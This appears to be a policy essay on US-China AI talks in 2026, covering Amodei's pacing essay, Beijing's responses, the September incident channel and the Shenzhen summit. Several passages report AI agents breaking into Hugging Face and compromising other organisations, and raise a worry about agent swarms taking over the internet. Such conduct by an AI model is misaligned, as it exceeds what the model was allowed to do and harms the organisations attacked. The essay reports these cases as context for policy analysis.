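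Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos gave Washington reasons to talk. Estimates put the best Chinese models roughly six to twelve months behind, so China would soon have something similar. If the United States made its companies test such models before release and China did not, American companies would lose time to their competitors. And if Washington kept the models away from criminals, they could download a Chinese one a few months later.

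Americans had not softened their language before the policy changed. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). The change followed a new danger, as the argument from interests predicts.

Mythos was probably not the only cause. Trump and Xi had agreed to a trade truce the previous autumn, and the Beijing summit was likely the first of four meetings between them in 2026, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). China also hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. A frightening model is more likely to lead to talks when the two leaders are already due to meet and both want something else from the meeting.

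At their summit on 13–15 May, the US and China agreed to start official talks on AI, but they had announced few details by July. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were more doubtful about what the new channels would produce.

People on both sides took the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent had credited the American lead for China's willingness to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Dulles interpreted Soviet concessions in the same way. This interpretation did not stop the talks, and an official who thinks the other side is weak may even be more eager to negotiate.

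After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organisations. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists later incidents involving Google's Gemini and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. By September both governments had domestic examples of models acting in ways their developers had not intended.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's replies

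On 12 September, twelve days before Xi and Trump were to meet in Washington, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development of the most capable models. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

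He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

In the same essay, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if nothing went wrong, he argued, the projects could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling, distillation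 and the remote use of data centres abroad.

This framing is harsh but not uniformly negative. The phrase "CCP-associated projects" does blur the line between companies and the party. But Amodei's fear of military domination is mainly about what a Chinese lead would make possible, and his third step assumes that China might keep an agreement. The weakest part is his contrast between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that he gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Chinese companies do publish fewer safety results, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

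Beijing replied to Amodei's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it fearmongering that would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times complained that the essay was full of "containment provisions". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

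Guo's reply was mostly about tone, while the other two were mostly about the controls. The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Only Liu Shaoshan, of a research institute in Shenzhen, focused on how people describe AI. He argued that once people say AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

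The timing also suggests that the wording was not the main cause. China's state broadcaster had attacked Anthropic about two weeks before the essay, and American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models, including Anthropic's, a few days before it. In June, Bessent had called a Chinese lead America's biggest AI risk, yet Beijing still dealt with him as the chief American negotiator. Beijing may have been more tolerant of Bessent because it needed him, whereas it had nothing to lose by insulting the head of an American company.

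Beijing was therefore probably responding mostly to the chip controls, and the words "grave danger" made its reply easier to write. A firmer conclusion would require a comparison, such as with Beijing's response to an essay that requested the same controls in neutral language.

Amodei's plan would still have had a problem if it had been described in neutral language. He wanted American companies to slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. With an eight-month lead, they could spend at most eight months on extra safety work before Chinese companies caught up. Tighter chip controls would allow a longer pause by lengthening the lead, but they would also keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington would have to threaten to restrict trade to get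 a mutual deal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side while Washington restricted China's computing power.

In a letter to The Straits Times on 24 September 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after the way the CEO's essay had labelled it. Within two days, China had agreed to a dialogue. Falcucci's other argument is stronger. He cited a study showing that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat, and warned that the essay could have this effect in the West.

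### What the September state visit produced

The US and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term shortly before Xi's visit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The prospects for talks had looked poor. On 8 September Bessent had said of a pause in AI development, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Five days later Trump had written that "whoever wins AI, wins".

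The Chinese broadcaster's attack on Anthropic included what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks, which were that the two sides first separate genuine security threats from technological competition and that American rules apply equally to American companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States had already met much of the second condition. Washington had delayed the release of American models while leaving Chinese open models alone, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits from 2028. Readers who dismissed the broadcaster's article for its hostility could therefore have missed a usable offer.

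On 25 and 26 September the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House text used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the leaders had agreed on Trump's term. The difference could matter if an official had to decide whether an ordinary chatbot's failure was an "SI incident".

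Before the visit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had recommended five results. They are a useful measure of what the governments achieved:

| Proposal | Result in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent dangers | Agreed, as the incident channel |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | None announced |
| A working group on slowing AI development, with a date to meet | A general dialogue, next due in November |
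| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None announced |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control | Separate texts about "risks and benefits" |

The governments made specific commitments on trade but not on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China promised to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the leaders extended their trade truce by two months. They set no limits on AI and described no tests. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

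Before the visit, Samm Sacks told ABC News that a formal agreement might be almost impossible, and that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI was a risk to both countries. They did so, and an American official who proposes a meeting with Chinese AI experts can now cite the president's own agreement.

The incident channel could be the most useful result, because officials in a crisis often misread each other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes an unofficial simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company by accident, officials could quickly call to explain what had happened.

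A call about an AI incident helps only if the other government answers and believes the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September texts do not define an incident or set a time limit for reporting one. A government might also hesitate to report a failure that revealed a secret model or embarrassed one of its companies.

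### Shenzhen and the missing paper

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a regional summit in Shenzhen. The US had just issued its rule on overseas data centres, but China went ahead with the meeting, as it had after earlier restrictions.

The leaders still disagreed about rules for AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said the technology should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to set some basic guardrails. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without explaining what it meant.

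The most important claim came from Bessent, who said the two countries agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear decisions. But both governments put the Lima statement in writing. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the new agreement, and the public knows about it from one American official's interview.

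"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who has three seconds to approve a target that an AI system chose is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Chinese and American commanders could interpret the promise differently and each believe they were keeping it.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and their governments might count that as the exchange, but it can't replace a meeting of officials who know how the models work. The November date was one of the few checkable commitments in the September texts, so whether the governments kept it matters more than another general statement would.

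In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised the White House for the incident channel. American policy that autumn was a modest version of what he had asked for, and Beijing had accepted talks on those terms.

### What better framing could have changed

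The agreements so far amount to coordination at most. The two governments have promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are keeping the last two promises. They have not announced any joint testing or any limit on how fast companies develop AI. Hostile framing has not blocked statements and communication channels, but it may still block closer work, such as joint laboratories.

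Less hostile framing might have saved some time. With less suspicion on both sides, China might have sent more scientists to Geneva, and the United States might have invited Chinese scientists to San Francisco afterward. The larger loss was in 2025, when Washington held no official AI talks with China. The race narrative may have contributed by making China seem more dangerous than AI. But Mythos led Washington to change its policy within weeks, even though the narrative stayed the same, so the main reason for the lack of talks in 2025 was probably that Washington was not alarmed enough about AI.

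Friendlier language seems unlikely to have produced an agreement to slow down, since Trump opposed such limits at home and Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown. But framing could still matter. Bessent gave his expectation that the Chinese won't pause as the reason for American policy, as a player in the assurance game would. If Chinese officials reason the same way about Americans, both sides could be refusing an agreement that both would prefer. American negotiators could learn more by asking what China would accept, and how it would prove compliance, than by softening their language.

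Trump's remarkable warmth toward Xi in September may well have helped the governments agree, since his opinion mattered more to Beijing than any other American's. But Biden still got the statement on nuclear weapons after calling Xi a dictator in public, taxing Chinese cars and restricting Chinese chips, which is evidence against the strong claim.
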